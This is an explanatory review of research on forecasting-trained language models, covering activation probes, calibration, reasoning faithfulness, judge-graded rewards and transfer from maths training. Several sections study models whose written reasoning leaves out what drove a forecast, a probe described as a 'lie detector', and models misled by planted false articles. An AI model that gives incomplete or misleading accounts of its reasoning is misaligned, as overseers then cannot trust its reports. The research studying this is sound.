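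The researchers next trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. They chose one that reads layer 21 of 36, late in the model's reasoning. On 302 test questions, with ten attempts at each, the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was nearly calibrated below 50% but overconfident above it. It was right 70% of the time when it stated 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%.

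The evidence is mixed on whether the model has an accurate estimate but reports a different one, as the title *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* suggests. The probe and the model's stated confidence were almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe's only advantage was that it was better calibrated, because it had been trained on thousands of known outcomes. A formula fitted to the same outcomes could also correct 93% to 70% without reading any activations, so the model may never have represented 70% as its own estimate.

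For two general-purpose models without forecasting training, the probes did find information that the stated confidence lacked:

| | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B forecaster | 0.093 | 0.044 | about 0.76 | about 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the AUROC comparison after excluding attempts whose reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability. The probe still had a clear advantage of 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, but its advantage of 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash could have been chance. Forecasting training may teach a model to use all its information about an answer when stating its confidence, which would explain why the 8B forecaster shows no such gap. But the three models differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to run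 the same probes on Qwen3-8B before and after forecasting training.

The 8B forecaster's stated confidence was much less useful on unfamiliar questions from Al Jazeera, where its ECE rose to 0.178 and its AUROC fell to 0.587, not far above chance. The probe was also worse calibrated there than on the main test, with an ECE of 0.140. Two of the newer question sets did not include news articles, which may explain some of the decline. Still, if the model had learned a general skill of judging its own answers, its confidence should have stayed more reliable on another set of news questions.

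The team found a larger gap between activations and words on maths. They trained Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards right answers and calibrated confidence separately, then tested it on unfamiliar competition problems. A probe of its activations had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used the probabilities the model had given to the words of its response. Correcting the model's stated confidence with isotonic regression gave slightly better calibration than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. So after calibration training, the activations still held useful information that the model's words left out, but a simple correction was enough to fix the scale of its stated confidence.

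### Does the written reasoning produce the forecast?

Sarfati and colleagues tested how much the written reasoning matters. They compared the answers the 32B forecaster gave after reasoning freely with those it gave when they supplied an empty reasoning section, which made it answer immediately.

Reasoning before answering hardly changed the model's confidence. The model was generally most confident on the same questions with and without reasoning (the rank correlation was 0.90), and reasoning did not consistently raise or lower its confidence. On 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%.

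The model may still do much of its weighing of the evidence before it writes a word, as it processes the prompt and the articles in it. A probe applied to the 8B forecaster at the end of the prompt could predict whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.76. But the 32B experiment suggests that most of the forecast doesn't depend on the argument the model writes down. That experiment didn't include an untrained version of the model, so it can't show whether forecasting training caused this.

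The 8B forecaster also depends heavily on finding the answer in its articles. It was right 86–94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer and 26–33% when none did. Picking the right candidate from several articles is a useful skill, but it helps less on problems where the model has to come up with the possibilities itself.

If the written reasoning reflects what drives the forecast, it should change when important evidence is removed. Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, for 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the stated confidence over three attempts, with and without the article, and measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed beyond its normal variation. Confidence moved by more than five points in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of those (23%) the wording changed no more than it normally varies.

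Some of those cases may be noise. If the model's stated confidence varied between attempts at the same prompt with a standard deviation of seven points, averages of three attempts would differ by more than five points in about 38% of comparisons by chance. The actual share was 35%. When a forecast moves by chance, there is no reason to expect its reasoning to change. The measure of wording could also miss a change in a single important sentence, because it counts shared words and matching strings of characters. The 23% is therefore rough and could be too high.

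The result was different when the researchers added false evidence. For each of 489 questions, they had another language model write a misleading article and inserted it among the real ones. The forecaster relied on the false article and cited it on 81% of the questions. On another 15% it mentioned the article but did not follow it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%). The model usually disclosed what had influenced it but was bad at judging whether to believe it. Its training used real news, so it had little practice at doubting a source.

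Sarfati and colleagues describe their probe as a "lie detector". When they removed or added an article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the model's confidence 84% of the time, and 79% of the time in the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. This makes probes useful for checking for influences that the written reasoning leaves out. But a model that omits an influence isn't necessarily lying, because it may be unable to tell which article affected its forecast. The probe also uses activations from the same attempts as the forecasts, so its estimate can reflect random changes in the model's confidence as well as real effects of the evidence.

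A model can give an accurate probability with an incomplete explanation, so readers can't rely on its written reasoning to tell whether a forecast depends on one doubtful article. A safer test is to remove the article, run the model several times and see whether the forecast changes.

### Getting more from the same evidence

A model can reason better even if its written explanation is incomplete, so another way to test its reasoning is to keep the evidence fixed and look at what the model concludes from it. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, a forecasting system that allows this test. One group of agents searches for evidence while a question is still open, and a second group makes the forecast from the stored results. Reinforcement learning changes only the second group, so any gain comes from using the same evidence better.

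In tests on two models, training on forecasting questions raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by only 1.3 points. On numerical questions, which the model answers with a range, the score rose by 0.31 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that training mainly improves calibration. They point out that accuracy changes only when a model switches its top answer. If a model raises the probability of a correct answer from 55% to 80%, its forecast is much better but its accuracy stays the same.

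However, the two results use different question types and scales, so they can't show that calibration improved more than accuracy. The numerical score falls when a range is too wide or misses the outcome. A model can raise the score by making a better central estimate, which is closer to accuracy than to calibration. A fairer comparison would report accuracy, ECE and AUROC on the same multiple-choice questions.

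EvoForesight also learns without changing any weights, by turning records of past forecasts into written advice that its agents can look up later. With advice from 262 records, the Brier score improved from 0.135 to 0.122. On question types that followed a familiar template, the agents did at least as well with 44% fewer searches and other tool calls. On unfamiliar ones, they made 13% more tool calls, and their average percentage error fell from 3.40% to 2.31%. This is fairly direct evidence that forecasting experience can improve how an agent investigates a question. But much of the advice concerns particular kinds of data, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on more forecasts. Han and colleagues' claim that FutureWorld improves general reasoning has the same limitation.

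*AlphaBet* separates better reasoning from lower confidence more clearly. It compares the trained and untrained models' forecasts both when they read identical articles and when they see only the question. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771 on the paper's Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

| | No articles | Same articles | Improvement from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.099 |
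| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.123 |

Without articles, the untrained model's forecasts were worse than giving every outcome equal probability, and the trained model's were about as good as that. This improvement is roughly 60% of the total gain, and probably comes mostly from the model no longer being overconfident. But the articles also improved the trained model's forecasts about a quarter more than the untrained model's. We would expect this if training helped the model use evidence better, although the researchers didn't test whether this smaller difference could be due to chance. When the trained agent did its own research, its top answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the untrained agent, so training improved its choice of answers as well as its stated probabilities.

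The agent practised forecasting the same event on several dates. One version kept a notebook of its beliefs and evidence from one date to the next, while another started afresh each time. The version without a notebook did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.626 against 0.630 on Polymarket events and 0.528 against 0.545 on FutureX. The researchers suggest that the notebook didn't help because each forecast earned its own reward, so the agent got no credit for notes that improved later forecasts. The agent learned to make a new forecast at different distances from the outcome. The experiment doesn't show that it learned to update its beliefs correctly as news arrived, which Chandak and colleagues hope forecasting training will teach.

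### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Chai and colleagues trained their agent, DeepForecaster, on a judge model's grades for its reasoning, because outcomes are too noisy to separate sound reasoning from luck. After each stage of research, the agent writes down its current probabilities, the evidence, what it has searched for and what to look into next. The system then clears everything else from the agent's working text. The judge grades the agent's searches, evidence, inferences and probabilities, and the accuracy of its notes. Each of these five aspects has three criteria, worth 0 to 2 points each, and the reward is the average, scaled to between 0 and 1. If the agent makes a serious error, the reward is −1.

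Before reinforcement learning, the agent learned to take these notes by imitating examples. The table shows what the rewards added, using two different training algorithms, PPO and GRPO:

| | Brier score, ForecastBench | Brier score, Polymarket | Accuracy, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
| GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |

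Training rewarded sound reasoning, but on Polymarket it improved only the probabilities. Accuracy fell by one question out of 126. The agent trained with PPO made 26 forecasts with at least 90% confidence, and all 26 were right. The original model was overconfident: when its confidence was above 80%, 77% of its forecasts were right. More caution alone is unlikely to explain this improvement, because the trained agent made about as many forecasts above 90% as the original model did.

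This is some of the best evidence that better reasoning leads to better forecasts, since the agent improved without being rewarded for accuracy. But the judge's influence is hard to separate from the effect of good reasoning. One of the judge's criteria is whether a probability has a sound basis, so it may favour probabilities close to its own. The agent can't simply have copied the judge, because the judge model scored 0.174 when forecasting the same Polymarket questions, worse than the agent's 0.147. However, the judge model didn't have the note-taking system, which alone improved the untrained agent's score from 0.221 to 0.193.

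The same rewards worked less well when the agent didn't take notes and got one grade for its whole attempt. In that setup, PPO lowered accuracy on Polymarket from 70% to 65%, while GRPO raised it to 74%. Chai and colleagues didn't train a copy of DeepForecaster on real outcomes, so their results don't show that grading the reasoning works better than grading the forecast.

Grading written reasoning also assumes that the text accurately records how the model reached its forecast, and Sarfati and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that it always does. A model might learn to write more convincing arguments while its forecasts depend on something else. DeepForecaster's reasoning grew from about 33,000 tokens per question before training to 38,000 with PPO and 41,000 with GRPO. Removing one piece of evidence at a time, as Sarfati and colleagues did, could show whether the longer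 reasoning is also more faithful.

### Comparison with training on mathematics

Mathematics shows what broader transfer can look like. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. Another imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind, including the other reasoning average for reinforcement learning, recalculated from the four scores:

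| | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on maths raised scores on all three kinds of test. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA-Diamond and from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding test. No trained forecaster has shown gains like these outside forecasting, and Chandak and colleagues don't claim any such gains in OpenForecaster-8B's accuracy on general benchmarks.

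Part of the difference comes from the starting models. Qwen3-14B-Base had not been trained to follow instructions, so maths practice may have taught it to work through a problem and give a clear answer, which helps on almost any test. Its score on a planning test rose from 10.7 to over 65 with either kind of training, which is hard to explain by better mathematics. OpenForecaster-8B started from a model that already worked through problems and gave clear answers. A fair comparison would train one copy of the same model on maths questions and another on forecasting questions, then run Huan and colleagues' twelve tests on both.

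Maths may also be better practice for careful argument than forecasting, because bad reasoning rarely earns the reward on a hard maths problem, while a forecasting model can raise its reward by changing only the final number. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly made their model more likely to use words that connect the steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so". Training by imitation changed the use of many more words, many of them irrelevant to the task.

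The imitation results also matter for forecasting, because several developers train their models to copy successful forecasts before or instead of using reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues' model lost more than half its score on ordinary tasks after learning to copy another model's maths solutions, and its score on a test of recognising hallucinations fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Copying forecasts might not do the same damage, but developers who test only forecasting wouldn't notice if it did.

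Huan and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, so their results don't show that maths is better training overall. Damani and colleagues showed that maths problems can also teach calibration if the reward scores the model's confidence. Developers can therefore train reasoning and calibration on the same problems, and researchers have yet to show that forecasting teaches either one better than maths does.
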